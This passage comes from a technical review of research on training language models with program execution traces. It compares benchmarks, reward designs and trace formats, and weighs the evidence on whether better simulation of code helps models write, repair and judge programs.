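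REval also introduced Incremental Consistency, the measure that penalises a right answer after a wrong one. It follows the order of the tasks in the table. A model scores 1 for getting all four right, 1/2 for only the first three, 1/4 for only the first two and 1/8 for only the first. Any other pattern scores 0, including a right output after a wrong state. GPT-4-Turbo scored 42.5 out of 100, and the average was 10.3. Tang and colleagues report accuracy on the four tasks but not this score, which would show how often their model's right outputs follow wrong answers about the run.

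### What each reward improved

Tang and colleagues trained several versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on programs from the same collection. In the last two rows, the model answered both kinds of step question, but only one kind counted toward the reward. All figures are percentages.

| Training | CRUXEval-O | CRUXEval, input | Coverage | State | Path | REval output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
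| None | 61.0 | 66.0 | 78.6 | 51.7 | 49.7 | 60.3 |
| Output-only RL | 74.9 | 76.5 | 83.2 | 65.1 | 50.4 | 77.3 |
| SFT, then output-only RL | 83.5 | 84.3 | 84.4 | 67.2 | 51.4 | 82.3 |
| SFT, then white-box RL | 85.6 | 81.0 | 85.8 | 74.5 | 73.0 | 83.2 |
| Same, only next-line questions count | 84.1 | 82.6 | 86.0 | 68.8 | 74.7 | 82.5 |
| Same, only variable questions count | 84.9 | 82.1 | 84.9 | 75.7 | 54.6 | 82.1 |

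Rewarding intermediate steps mainly improved the model's answers about those steps. SFT and an output-only reward raised the CRUXEval-O score by 22.5 points but path accuracy by only 1.7. The white-box reward then added 21.6 points on path and 7.3 on state, but only 2.1 on CRUXEval-O, which is little more than the benchmark's noise. Input prediction fell by 3.3 points, although both versions were trained on the same number of input-prediction examples.

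Rewarding only the output improved the intermediate steps more than the objection to it suggests. State accuracy rose from 51.7% to 65.1% with no warm-up and no reward for states, presumably because a model often needs the right values to reach the right output. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for a different task, in which a model labels each step of a solution as right or wrong and then judges the whole solution. The step labels improve even though the reward depends only on the final judgement.

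The row for SFT and output-only RL has the same state and path scores that a later paper lists for *CodeReasoner* (2025), an earlier model trained with instruction tuning followed by RL, and its coverage and output scores are exactly 2.0 points lower. This may be a coincidence, but if some figures came from the earlier model, the row wouldn't be a clean comparison of rewards on the same data. The low path score is believable either way, since the version without SFT scored 50.4%.

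### Does a right answer about a step mean a true step?

The gain on path is too large to be noise, but some of the improvement could come from practice with similar questions. Both the training questions and REval's ask for a variable's value and type after a line runs, and for the line that runs next.

The last two rows of the table support this. When only next-line questions counted, path rose to 74.7%, but state was 68.8%, barely above the output-only version's 67.2%. When only variable questions counted, state rose to 75.7%, but path only to 54.6%. If the training had mainly made the model better at simulating programs, training on each kind of question should have improved the other more. Coverage is perhaps the fairest test, since none of the versions were trained on it and a model that can predict the path can also predict which lines run. The full white-box reward raised coverage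 by only 1.4 points.

It is also strange that path is so hard. In Execution Tuning, the trained models predicted the next line more reliably than the variable values. A model that gets 82% of REval's outputs right must handle most branches correctly somewhere in its reasoning, so its 51.4% on path probably reflects trouble with the question as well as with the program. How researchers ask a question affects the results. *CodeMind* (2024) got more correct outputs than REval from the same models on the same programs, and attributes this to its prompt.

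The training prompt in the paper's appendix gives the program with numbered lines, asks for the output, and then lists the step questions. The model writes its reasoning in one block, followed by a list of answers, and the reward depends only on the list. If the model incorrectly wrote 3, 7, 8 in its reasoning but gave the right values in the list, it would still get the full reward.

A model usually takes its answers from its reasoning, so the reward should also push the reasoning towards true values. But the questions also specify which lines and loop iterations to work out. When someone asks only what a function returns, the model has no such list and must select which values to mention. Tang and colleagues didn't measure how many of those values are true.

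They do give an example of the difference in reasoning. A program compares every pair of numbers in a list but skips pairs where both positions are the same. The output-only model's reasoning misses this condition and pairs the first number with itself, while the white-box model's reasoning correctly moves on to the second number. However, this is a single chosen case, and the prompt asks specifically about the line in question.

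### Rewarding values inside the explanation

*StepCodeReasoner* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ties the reward more closely to what the model writes. GPT-4o adds print statements to a program, and the model must go through them in order, reasoning in words before stating what each one prints. Running the program in an interpreter gives the true output, so a script can check every stated value. When GPT-4o judged such values instead, it was right only 72.6% of the time.

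They also give credit at each print statement, in addition to a reward for the final answer. Part of this credit compares the stated value with the other attempts' values at the same point. The other part depends on what follows:

credit = r × (1 + share of later values that are right)

Here r is 1 for a true value and 0 for a false one. A true value gets a reward of 2 if all later values are true and 1.5 if half of them are, while a false value gets nothing. The update can therefore favour one value in an attempt over another, which isn't possible with ExecVerify's single number. But the reward for the final answer still applies to the whole text, including any false values.

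Wang and colleagues also measured step accuracy on CRUXEval-O, counting only the printed values:

| Model | Printed values right | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, untrained | 51.2% | 75.2% |
| CodeReasoner | 63.5% | 85.6% |
| SFT, then output-only RL | 66.3% | 84.5% |
| StepCodeReasoner | 80.7% | 91.6% |

This is better evidence than REval's about what a model writes on its way to an answer. With the step reward, step accuracy rises by 14.4 points and outcome accuracy by 7.1. (Another table in the paper puts the output-only version's final score at 88.0%, which would halve the second gain.)

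False values remain common even when the answer is right. The formula used above for faulty translations implies that at least 21.5% of the printed values are false in the output-only model's right-answer runs, and at least 11.9% in StepCodeReasoner's, if runs with right and wrong answers have equally many print statements. Runs with wrong answers are probably longer, which would lower both figures. In one of the paper's worked cases, three of the six printed values are false, including the return value, but the final answer is right and the attempt earns 1.48 of 2 points.

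The checks also have gaps. GPT-4o isn't allowed to put print statements inside loops, because the printouts would get too long. In `sum_odd`, the model would state that `total` is 0 at the start and 8 after the loop, so its reasoning could still include the incorrect 7 without reducing the reward. The reward also doesn't cover the reasoning between the printed values, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

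The model's advantage also depends on the print statements. It averaged 91.1% on CRUXEval's two halves with them, but 84.8% when the researchers removed them and had it answer directly, which is below CodeReasoner's 86.0%. Like the scratchpad models, it seems to benefit mainly from writing the states down.

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CodeRL+*, combine the two kinds of task. While a model learns to write programs, they run its failed attempts and have it predict the final value of every variable. The reward is the share it gets right. They found that RL that rewarded programs only for passing tests barely improved a model's ability to predict these values. When they rewarded output prediction instead of variable values, the model did worse on every task they tried. But final values also leave out what happens in the middle of a loop. For `sum_odd([3, 4, 5])`, they are `total =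 8` and `n = 5`, which also fit the false account 3, 7, 8.

Jiang and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple predictors, to estimate a variable's value during the run from the model's internal activity at the point where it writes the variable's name. The probes made smaller errors on the CodeRL+ model than on the untrained model or the one trained only on passing tests. This suggests that the training changed more than how the model answers questions. They didn't probe the version that practised only output prediction, so the improvement may not depend on rewarding variable values.

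## Where do trace-trained models still state false values?

CWM gets about 97% of single states right on CRUXEval. In *Debugging Code World Models*, Rahmani (2026) studied the errors by having CWM write full traces, limited to about 8,000 tokens each, for the 800 programs in CRUXEval-O and for 723 calls to programs from HumanEval, a set of hand-written coding problems.

| Result | CRUXEval-O | HumanEval |
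|---|---|---|
| Right output | 85.0% | 91.4% |
| Wrong output | 14.2% | 4.5% |
| Trace hits the token limit | 0.8% | 4.1% |

Rahmani examined only failed runs, so the analysis leaves out any false states in traces that end in the right answer. The error study by Abdollahi and colleagues leaves them out too.

### Most of the wrong outputs are strings

The correct output is a string in 46% of CRUXEval-O problems, but in 73% of the problems CWM gets wrong. The last column below gives the failure rate for each output type, calculated from the shares in the paper.

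| Type of output | Share of all outputs | Share of wrong outputs | How often CWM is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| String | 46.4% | 72.8% | 22% |
| Integer | 12.1% | 11.4% | 13% |
| True or false | 6.1% | 3.5% | 8% |
| List | 24.6% | 8.8% | 5% |
| Dictionary | 8.4% | 0% | 0% |

On HumanEval, strings also make up a larger share of wrong outputs (44%) than of all outputs (17%), though only 32 outputs were wrong.

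Many of the mistakes are small. In one program, CWM fails to strip the final "2" from "XQuery 2.2". In another, it reverses a row of digits and writes 61452 instead of 641524. The type of the output only roughly indicates the type of the error. For example, one program compares the positions of characters in a string and returns a count, and CWM answers 11 instead of 10. The wrong output is an integer, but the mistake probably involves the string. Conversely, Rahmani attributes one wrong string to a miscounted loop.

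To separate the effect of data type from that of the rest of the program, Rahmani wrote programs that chain functions, applying each to the result of the one before. CWM simulated ten five-function chains for each of seven types other than strings, including lists, sets and single characters, and got all seventy right. For strings, Rahmani took 25 functions from another group's dataset and kept the 15 that CWM got right at least nine times out of ten when tested individually. CWM then simulated 100 random chains of these functions at each length.

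| Functions in the chain | Right output | Expected if calls fail independently |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| 2 | 75% | 91% |
| 3 | 58% | 87% |
| 4 | 39% | 82% |
| 5 | 25% | 79% |

The last column shows what the formula for compounding errors predicts with p = 0.953. CWM does far worse than that, even with two functions. Part of the gap may come from the selection, because keeping the functions that did well in ten tries favours some that were lucky. But the strings also become harder to handle as the chain goes on. One chain in the paper starts with "qgjucy" and puts a hyphen between the letters, which gives "q-g-j-u-c-y". The next function lowercases characters at even positions and uppercases those at odd positions, counting from 0. It would turn the original word into "qGjUcY", but with the hyphens every letter is at an even position, so nothing changes. To get this right, the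 model has to track the position of every character.

Rahmani attributes the errors to strings rather than to chaining. Ruling out chaining seems right for simple operations, though ten samples per type is very few. A model that is right 75% of the time would still get all ten right about 6% of the time. It is less certain that strings are the cause, because the string functions are also harder. Many of them process every character in turn, while the other chains use functions such as doubling a number, adding a 0 to the end of a list or computing `x and True`. A fairer comparison would apply the same operation to a string and to a list of its characters.

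### The tokenization explanation

Rahmani proposes that the cause is that the model receives text as tokens instead of characters. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, in which common sequences of characters have their own tokens. The split depends on the surrounding text, so the same characters can become different tokens in different places.

In one CRUXEval program, Python splits the string "a-.-.b" wherever the separator "-." occurs:

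| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| the separator alone | `-.` |
| the string to split | `a` `-` `.-` `.` `b` |

The separator occurs twice in the string but never as its own token, because the tokenizer has joined the dot of the first separator to the hyphen of the second. To find the separators, the model would have to recover the characters in each token and regroup them. The right answer is "a", an empty string and "b", but CWM gives "a", "-" and "b".

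In an error analysis of their trace-trained Llama models, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues also blamed tokenization for string-indexing errors. They point out that punctuation separates the elements of a list but not the characters of a string, which would fit CWM's much lower failure rate on lists. Another possible reason they give is that CRUXEval's strings may look unlike anything in the training data. Their models also made mistakes with `istitle`, a method that checks capitalization, as did Llama before trace training.

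Rahmani's other token example is harder to explain this way. A program searches " BaB " for a "B" with a space on each side. There is none, but CWM reports a match at position 1. Here too, a token from the search text is missing from the longer string. One would expect this to make real matches hard to find, but the model reported a false one. So a token mismatch may make errors more likely, but it doesn't predict what the error will be.

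Rahmani also rewrote the programs CWM had failed on. One change puts each part of a nested expression on its own line, so that the trace shows the intermediate values. The other replaces some string methods with a loop over a list of single characters. Together, the changes raised the CRUXEval-O score from 85.0% to 90.4%, recovering about a third of the failures, but they added only 3 to 5 points on the string chains.

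That small gain is weak evidence against the tokenization explanation, because the loops replace only operations that search for, count or replace a single character, and hardly any of the functions in the chains use these. The larger gain on CRUXEval-O is also hard to interpret, because Rahmani doesn't report the effect of each change separately. The rewriting covered only failed programs, so the score doesn't account for any right answers that rewriting would have made wrong.

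One way to test the explanation is to change the tokens but keep the text the same. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) split prompts into single characters and gave them to models that had never been trained on text in this form. Llama 3.1 8B improved at counting letters (from 66.5% to 73.5%) and at choosing the right description of a piece of code (from 68.6% to 82.9%). But its score on CUTE, a benchmark of spelling and character manipulation, fell from 68.0% to 52.7%. Unfamiliar tokens also hurt performance, and this can outweigh the benefit of seeing each character.

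The experiment would be harder with CWM. Models that receive single characters still write ordinary tokens, so a researcher would have to split each new state into characters before CWM continued from it. Zheng and colleagues also found that models without instruction tuning wrote nonsense after such prompts. CWM has had instruction tuning, but it learned to write traces before that.

A simpler test would use pairs of programs that do the same thing to strings of the same length. The separator would keep its token inside the string in only one program of each pair. If tokenization causes the errors, most of them should occur in the programs where the separator loses its token. A test that needs more compute would train two models on the same traces, one of them with a separate token for every character in a string.

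### The right values for the wrong line

The second main test in *Debugging Code World Models* contains no strings. It comes from *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026), which Rahmani co-wrote. A program assigns whole numbers to five variables. Each line after that is a permutation, which moves the values between variables without changing them. The model has to give the value of each variable after 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 such lines.

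CWM writes every line and every state, and its answers count only if all five values are right. Its accuracy falls as the programs get longer and collapses beyond 64 lines. This looks like a failure to keep track of the values, but Rahmani found that the first mistake is usually in the line. CWM copies out a line that isn't the next one in the program, and every later state builds on it. A published example with three variables starts from a = 6, b = 6 and c = 8:

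| Next line in the program | Line CWM writes | True a, b, c | CWM's a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a, b, c = b, c, a` | the same | 6, 8, 6 | 6, 8, 6 |
| `a, b, c = b, a, c` | `a, b, c = c, a, b` | 8, 6, 6 | 6, 6, 8 |

The second state is false, but it is exactly what the line CWM wrote would produce.

Rahmani then reran the test with teacher forcing, which means supplying the correct line at each step so that CWM only had to predict the state. CWM still got 90% of the 128-line programs right. If mistakes are equally likely at every step and never cancel out, that is about one wrong state in 1,200.

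In this test, CWM fails at choosing the action, which is the next line to execute. In ordinary programs, the next line is usually easier for trace-trained models to predict than the variable values. The difference is probably due to the programs themselves, because a permutation program has up to 128 nearly identical lines, which makes it easy to lose track of the current one, while the values only need to be moved. CWM's format may make this worse, because its frames contain the text of each line but no line number. Adding line numbers, which CodeExecutor used in its traces, would be easy to try.

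The 90% shows that CWM can reliably move five integers around. It shouldn't be taken as CWM's accuracy on states in general, because the model's trouble with strings is also trouble with states. Rahmani also writes that the model can track states for "hundreds of steps", although the longest test has 128.

The experiment also gives evidence of causal faithfulness. When Rahmani changed only the written lines, the final answers changed too, so at least in this task, CWM's answer depends on the steps it writes.

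GPT-5's accuracy also falls as the programs get longer. The paper's comparison with GPT-5 is less informative, though, because GPT-5 was instructed to give only the final values, while CWM wrote out every state.

### The cost of writing every state

Some runs fail because the trace is too long. On HumanEval, nearly as many traces hit the token limit as ended in a wrong output. Judging by the average length of its CRUXEval traces, CWM uses about 26 tokens per frame, so an 8,000-token budget fits about 300 frames. In `sum_odd`, each odd number takes three frames, so a list of about a hundred odd numbers would use up the budget. Nested loops reach the limit sooner. For example, comparing every pair of characters in a string takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the string's length.

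Rahmani chose the limit, and CWM can handle about sixteen times as many tokens, so a larger limit would probably let some of these runs finish. It wouldn't help all of them. One program in the paper's catalogue inserts numbers into a list while looping over part of it. Rahmani attributes the cut-off trace to an infinite loop, but the real program ends and returns three numbers, because Python loops over a copy of that part of the list. CWM presumably looped over the growing list instead, and this mistake made the trace too long.

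The dynamic format is shorter and handles much longer runs, but it makes string indexing harder, so it could make CWM's most common kind of error more frequent.

Skipping states also saves tokens but lowers accuracy. Beck and colleagues found that making several attempts at a jump recovers some of the lost accuracy if any correct attempt counts as a success. A user who doesn't know the answer would still need a way to identify the correct attempt.

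Siems and colleagues used the permutation task to study how revealing the state less often affects a model. They fine-tuned a small Transformer, Qwen3-0.6B, on 64-line programs with print statements that reveal part of the state. When each line swapped only two variables, accuracy fell quickly as the print statements got further apart, up to one every four lines. When each line rearranged all the variables, the model never learned the task.

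Siems and colleagues also trained DeltaNet, a recurrent network that carries a fixed-size memory from one token to the next. One version learned the full task, with print statements up to eight lines apart, and kept working on programs longer than those in its training data. A Transformer trained on similar data did not. This suggests that Transformers need to see the program's state often because they are poor at tracking it when it isn't shown, and that other kinds of network might need to see it less often. But these models were small and the task was artificial. Siems and colleagues also argue that networks like DeltaNet will struggle when the code doesn't determine what happens next, for example when a branch depends on a random number.

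### Values in the middle of longer programs

The programs in CRUXEval have at most 13 lines. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from those behind TracePile and REval, tests models on 371 larger Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to difficult contest problems. For each of 400 cases, a model answers four questions, each in a fresh session and without running code. It predicts the program's output for an input that gives a short run and for one that gives a longer run. It also predicts the values of several variables at two points in the longer run, one inside a loop and one just after it.

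One contest program reads a string of zeros and ones and keeps a running count. It loops 5 times on its short input and 1,002 times on its long one. After 501 passes, the three variables the model has to predict have the values 63250, 500 and 500.

The researchers tested four general-purpose models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-27B. They discuss CWM but didn't test it. They don't describe any of the four models as trained on execution traces, though the training data may still include traces. *CodeAlchemy*, for example, describes a dataset of 1.3 million programs in 14 languages, with their traces, and a developer could easily add such data to a general mix. The scores therefore show how hard these questions are for recent models, but not whether trace training helps.

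| Model and reasoning setting | Output, short run | Output, long run | State inside loop | State after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, high | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |

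With reasoning off, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-27B got almost none of the states right. On a routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, even the best setting got only 6 of 120 questions right, and none of the 60 about states.

The last three columns cover the same long runs, so they can be compared. GPT-5.6 Sol got 77.0% of the outputs right but only 63.5% of the states after the loop. So for at least 13.5% of the runs, it gave the right output but a false value. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figure is at least 31%. The two answers come from separate sessions, so the model didn't necessarily write the false value while working out the right output. The state questions are also stricter, since every variable has to be right, including some that may not affect the output. Still, a model that worked out each state in turn would have to compute these values before reaching the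 output. Chen and colleagues note that a model could instead recognise the algorithm or find a formula for the result, and that accuracy alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

Chen and colleagues compared a short and a long Python run of each program and found that 528 answers changed from right to wrong on the longer run, while 147 changed from wrong to right. Compounding errors could explain this drop in accuracy, but so could the larger numbers, different branches and often longer answers that come with a longer input. After adjusting for the model, the kind of question and the source of the program, they estimate that doubling the length of a run raises the odds of an error by about 5%, with a margin of error that includes no effect.

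## Does trace training help a model write, repair and judge code?

The tests so far mostly measure how well a model can work out what a given program does. Programmers more often want a model to write a program, repair a faulty one or judge whether one is correct. The premise of *CWM* is that training a model on what code does when it runs should make it better at these tasks too.

There are good reasons to expect trace training to help a model write, repair and judge code. A model that can simulate its own draft of `sum_odd` could notice a mistake such as `total = n` and find the step where the total goes wrong. To judge someone else's program, it could search for an input that makes the program fail.

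But a model can only simulate a program that already exists, so simulation alone isn't enough to write code. Python's interpreter, for example, runs programs correctly but can't write them. The model also has to choose a method and simulate its draft before submitting it.

### Better simulation, the same programs

To see what each kind of training data contributed, Copet and colleagues compared four smaller models, each with 8 billion parameters. All four had the same pretraining on 6 trillion tokens, then mid-training on 1 trillion tokens from different data mixes. After fine-tuning the models, the researchers tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects. To solve each problem, the model has to edit the project so that its tests pass.

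| Mid-training data | CRUXEval-O | CRUXEval, input | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| General mix | 45.4% | 44.1% | 14.6% |
| plus code changes from GitHub | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
| plus execution traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
| plus recorded repair sessions | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

Training on the traces raised the model's output prediction score by 29 points, but the model solved one fewer problem on SWE-bench Verified. Chance can move a score on 500 problems by a point or two, so this result could hide a small benefit but not a large one. Training on the recorded repair sessions, which is roughly practice for the task being tested, added 3.7 points.

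Traces have a better chance of helping with short programs than with whole projects, where the work is very different from simulating a short function and a model can fail by editing the wrong file. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on a mix of coding and reasoning examples, making one version of each model with natural-language traces and one without. They produced the traces the same way as CWM's, and trained both versions of each model on 65 billion tokens.

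| Test | 7 billion parameters: without / with traces | 3 billion parameters: without / with traces |
|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval-O | 48.5% / 75.5% | 37.5% / 68.0% |
| MBPP | 63.4% / 63.2% | 52.2% / 52.4% |
| HumanEval+ | 65.2% / 65.9% | 54.3% / 53.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 41.4% / 41.3% | 19.5% / 20.3% |

This is the cleanest test of the simple form of the hypothesis, because the traces clearly made both models better at simulation and the amount of training was the same. Neither model got noticeably better or worse at writing programs. Execution Tuning likewise reports only small gains, and no clear one in writing code, from adding its traces to a fine-tuning mix.

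At least the traces did no harm in these mixes, whereas Nye and colleagues' model solved fewer MBPP problems after training on traces alone.

### A comparison of five trace formats

In the most sceptical study, *Do Code Semantics Help?* (2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (DeepSeek-Coder, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2) and concluded that traces have "limited usefulness" both in fine-tuning and at test time. They are a different group from the one behind StepCodeReasoner.

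The training data comes from APPS, a collection of contest problems with right and wrong solutions. APPS doesn't list who wrote each solution, so each wrong program was paired with a very similar right one, on the assumption that similar programs probably had the same author. The data includes only tests that the wrong program failed and the right one passed, along with the traces of those runs.

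The researchers first trained the models to turn the wrong program into the right one, then trained them on ordinary programming tasks from SemCoder's data. They tried five ways of writing the traces: comments in the code, as in NExT; CodeExecutor's list of states; a shorter list that leaves out unchanged variables; and two kinds of prose in SemCoder's style. A control used the same repairs without traces.

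These are their results for writing code. The last column gives the lowest and highest scores among the five formats.

| Model and test | No fine-tuning | Programming tasks only | Plus repairs, no traces | Plus repairs with traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, MBPP | 71.9% | 72.9% | 75.9% | 74.4–77.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, BigCodeBench | 41.5% | 43.7% | 45.4% | 44.0–45.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 40.8% | 12.6% | 35.7% | 29.0–36.1% |
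| Llama 3.1, MBPP | 58.6% | 73.7% | 59.1% | 59.4–61.9% |
| Llama 3.1, BigCodeBench | 31.4% | 44.1% | 31.6% | 30.4–33.4% |
| Llama 3.1, LiveCodeBench | 27.3% | 18.1% | 8.4% | 9.7–16.0% |
| Gemma 2, MBPP | 63.7% | 61.4% | 58.4% | 58.1–62.9% |
| Gemma 2, BigCodeBench | 29.8% | 26.8% | 25.1% | 26.9–29.5% |
| Gemma 2, LiveCodeBench | 32.8% | 12.6% | 6.7% | 8.0–13.0% |

(BigCodeBench is a set of tasks that draw on many Python libraries. The LiveCodeBench scores cover only its easy problems.)

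Wang and colleagues report that training without traces gave the best result in seven of the nine cases. That count includes five cases where the best model had no fine-tuning at all and two where it was not trained on the repairs. Training on the repairs without traces never gave the best result.

The table mostly shows that fine-tuning made the models worse, and that much of the damage came from training on repairs. Adding repairs to the training data lowered Llama's MBPP score from 73.7% to 59.1%, before any traces were added. Training on repairs even made the models worse at repair. On a separate set of faulty HumanEval programs, DeepSeek-Coder fell from 59.1% to 43.9% and Llama from 58.5% to 28.0%.

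Comparing the last two columns isolates the effect of the traces. The best of the five trace formats beats the control in all nine cases, but picking the best format after seeing the results favours the traces. Across all five formats, the trace versions score higher than the control in 31 of 45 comparisons, lower in 13, and the same in one. The average gain is about one point and comes from Llama and Gemma, while DeepSeek-Coder did slightly worse with traces.

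The researchers tested repair on 378 faulty solutions to MBPP problems. One kind of SemCoder prose beat the control for all three models, but only by five, one and five programs. The average over the five formats was slightly below the control for every model.

The traces also did not make these models better at simulation. On CRUXEval-O, the controls scored between 54.0% and 57.5%, and the trace versions averaged about 56% to 57%. Other groups gained 25 points or more on this test. Because the traces barely changed the models' ability to simulate code, the study provides little evidence about how better simulation would affect writing it.

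One likely reason is that the model practises reading traces but never has to predict one. According to the method section, the trace is in the prompt, next to the faulty program, and the model has to produce only the repaired code. However, the caption of the main results contradicts this by putting the trace in the model's output. An appendix includes versions that had to write the prose themselves. With DeepSeek-Coder, these scored 42.0% and 39.1% on the easy LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 31.5% and 29.0% when the same two kinds of prose were in the prompt. They did no better on MBPP or BigCodeBench, so this is only weak evidence that writing the prose helps more than reading it.

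The amount of data may also matter. Each version had between 20 and 33 million tokens of repairs with traces, and the researchers cut off every example at 2,048 tokens. Maimon and colleagues had about 80 million trace descriptions.

Wang and colleagues also gave traces at test time to models that had no trace training. A model wrote several candidate programs, a tool ran them, and either the model revised the failures or another model picked a winner. They report that traces didn't help in 36 of 56 comparisons, but this count includes ties. Traces helped in 21, hurt in 21 and made no difference in 14, going by the scores in their table. The scores also suggest that the test had just 26 problems. In an appendix, they report that traces in the prompt helped in 98 of 112 comparisons on the repair test. This agrees with NExT's gains, which also depended on having the trace in the prompt. A real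 trace seems to help a model that is looking for a known bug, whether or not the model has had special training.

### Where the gains appear

Tang and colleagues did find a gain in writing code. ExecVerify first trains a model on questions about program runs, then trains it to write programs. The resulting model averaged 57.1% on code generation, compared with 54.9% when the first stage rewarded only outputs and 53.9% with no reasoning stage. Training on output prediction therefore added 1 point, and rewarding the intermediate steps as well added another 2.2. These differences are small, and another training run might change them. But the comparison between the first two versions is useful because both were trained to reason about code before they were trained to write it.

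The second half of Maimon and colleagues' paper has the model use its simulations. A contest problem usually comes with one to four public tests, which give an input and the expected output, and a larger set of private tests that decide whether a solution counts. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train CWM's base model both to solve such problems and to predict what programs print. It then works in a loop:

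1. The model writes a program.
2. In a fresh session, it simulates the program on each public test and predicts the output. It doesn't see the expected output, which could bias its prediction.
3. In another session, it compares the predicted and expected outputs, and either submits the program or writes a new version.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 if it wrote a new version, up to a limit of ten programs.

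The code runs only at the end. The table shows how many problems the model solves with one submission on two sets of slightly under 300 problems each.

| Model | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| CWM as Meta released it | 49.0% | 57.4% |
| CWM trained further on contest problems | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| The loop, with simulated tests | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| The loop, with real test results | 65.3% | 63.8% |

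Simulated tests give about half the gain of real ones. The gain comes from repairing programs, not from writing better first drafts. On CodeContests, the first programs written in the loop solve 57.8% of the problems, 3 points fewer than the model trained only on solving them. Simulation then lets the model fix 10.4% of its solutions, though it also breaks 5.0% that were right. Models need further training to benefit from the loop. Without it, the scores of the released CWM and Qwen3-32B fell by 5 to 20 points when they used the loop.

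In a simpler use, the model writes several programs and submits the one it predicts will pass the most public tests. This scored 2 to 8 points higher than submitting a single attempt. The model already had those tests when it wrote the programs, so it evidently doesn't check its drafts against them very thoroughly unless it is made to.

The simulation can be useful here even when it's inaccurate. In the paper's worked example, a program has to decide whether someone can type a given string if some key presses are backspaces. The draft ignores a backspace when nothing has been typed yet, so it gets two of four questions wrong. The program would print four lines, but the model's predicted output, as published, has seven. That prediction still differs from the expected output, and the model finds the mistake and fixes it.

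These results suggest why the studies disagree. Training on traces reliably improves a model's ability to simulate code if the model has to produce the steps and sees enough of them. It improves code writing only modestly, and only when the model later practises writing or a procedure makes it simulate its own drafts. The choice of baseline also matters, because a gain over a model without the extra training can come from any of the added data, and a loss can come from fine-tuning that would have hurt with or without traces.

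### One run and every input

Judging whether a program is correct is harder than predicting what it does in one case, because a correct program usually has to work on every input it might get. One run can show that a program fails, but can't prove that it works on every input. If `sum_odd` returns 8 for `[3, 4, 5]`, that is little evidence of how it handles negative numbers.

Some claims are beyond the reach of any finite run. This is a simplified version of a C program from a study discussed below, where `x` is an unsigned integer, which can't be negative:

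```c
while (x != 0) {
    x = x - 2;
}
```

If `x` starts at 4, the loop ends after two passes. If it starts at 5, it reaches 1, and subtracting 2 from that wraps around to the largest number `x` can store. This number is odd, so the countdown misses 0 again. Somebody who watches the run sees only that it hasn't stopped yet. To know that it never will, they need to reason that subtracting 2 from an odd number always leaves an odd number, and 0 is even. An execution trace records the values of `x` but not this reasoning.

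In *CWM*, Copet and colleagues tested whether their model could make such judgements anyway. They had a language model translate C programs from verification competitions into Python, and checked by hand that the known answers still held. This gave 115 programs that always end and 115 that don't. The model had to either say that a program always ends or give an input on which it runs forever. If it gave an input, the researchers ran the program on it, and accepted the answer if the program was one of the 115 that don't always end and was still running after five seconds.

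| How the model answers | CWM | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| After brief written reasoning | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| In full reasoning mode | 0.94 | 0.94 | not tested |

Always answering "it ends" would score 50%. CWM and Qwen3-32B both score 94% in full reasoning mode, so trace training gives CWM no visible advantage. Without that mode, CWM does worse than Qwen3-32B. Traces may still have helped, because the two models differ in many other ways and their 94% scores are too close to the maximum to show much difference.

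The researchers had expected the task to be difficult, and they warn against reading too much into the result. The programs are small, and half of them don't terminate, whereas real software has hundreds or thousands of terminating loops for each one that runs forever. At a thousand to one, a model that misclassifies 6% of each kind would raise around sixty false alarms for every real infinite loop.

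### Traces that cover many inputs

An ordinary trace records a program's run on one input, but symbolic execution can cover many inputs at once. The tool gives each input a symbol instead of a value. When it reaches a branch, it follows both sides and records the condition for each. For the loop above, it would follow one path on which `x` is 0 and the loop never starts, and another on which `x` is anything else. If something goes wrong on a path, the recorded conditions show which inputs lead there.

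In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026) trained a model on records of this kind. They ran a symbolic execution tool called Soteria on a million self-contained C files from public code, which produced about 34,000 usable traces. In 3,208 of these, Soteria had proved that the program goes wrong on every possible input. The researchers continued pretraining Qwen3-8B on just these bug traces, 4.6 million tokens in all, which took about ten minutes on eight GPUs.

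The test has 500 C programs from a 2025 verification competition. The model has to predict whether a program has a certain property, such as always ending or never reading memory it shouldn't. The property holds for half of the programs. The last column below averages the two scores, so a model that always gives the same answer would get 50%.

| Training and mode | Right when the property holds | Right when it doesn't | Average |
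|---|---|---|---|
| None, no reasoning | 90.7% | 49.4% | 70.1% |
| C files without traces, no reasoning | 87.4% | 40.2% | 63.8% |
| All 34,000 traces, no reasoning | 83.8% | 39.9% | 61.9% |
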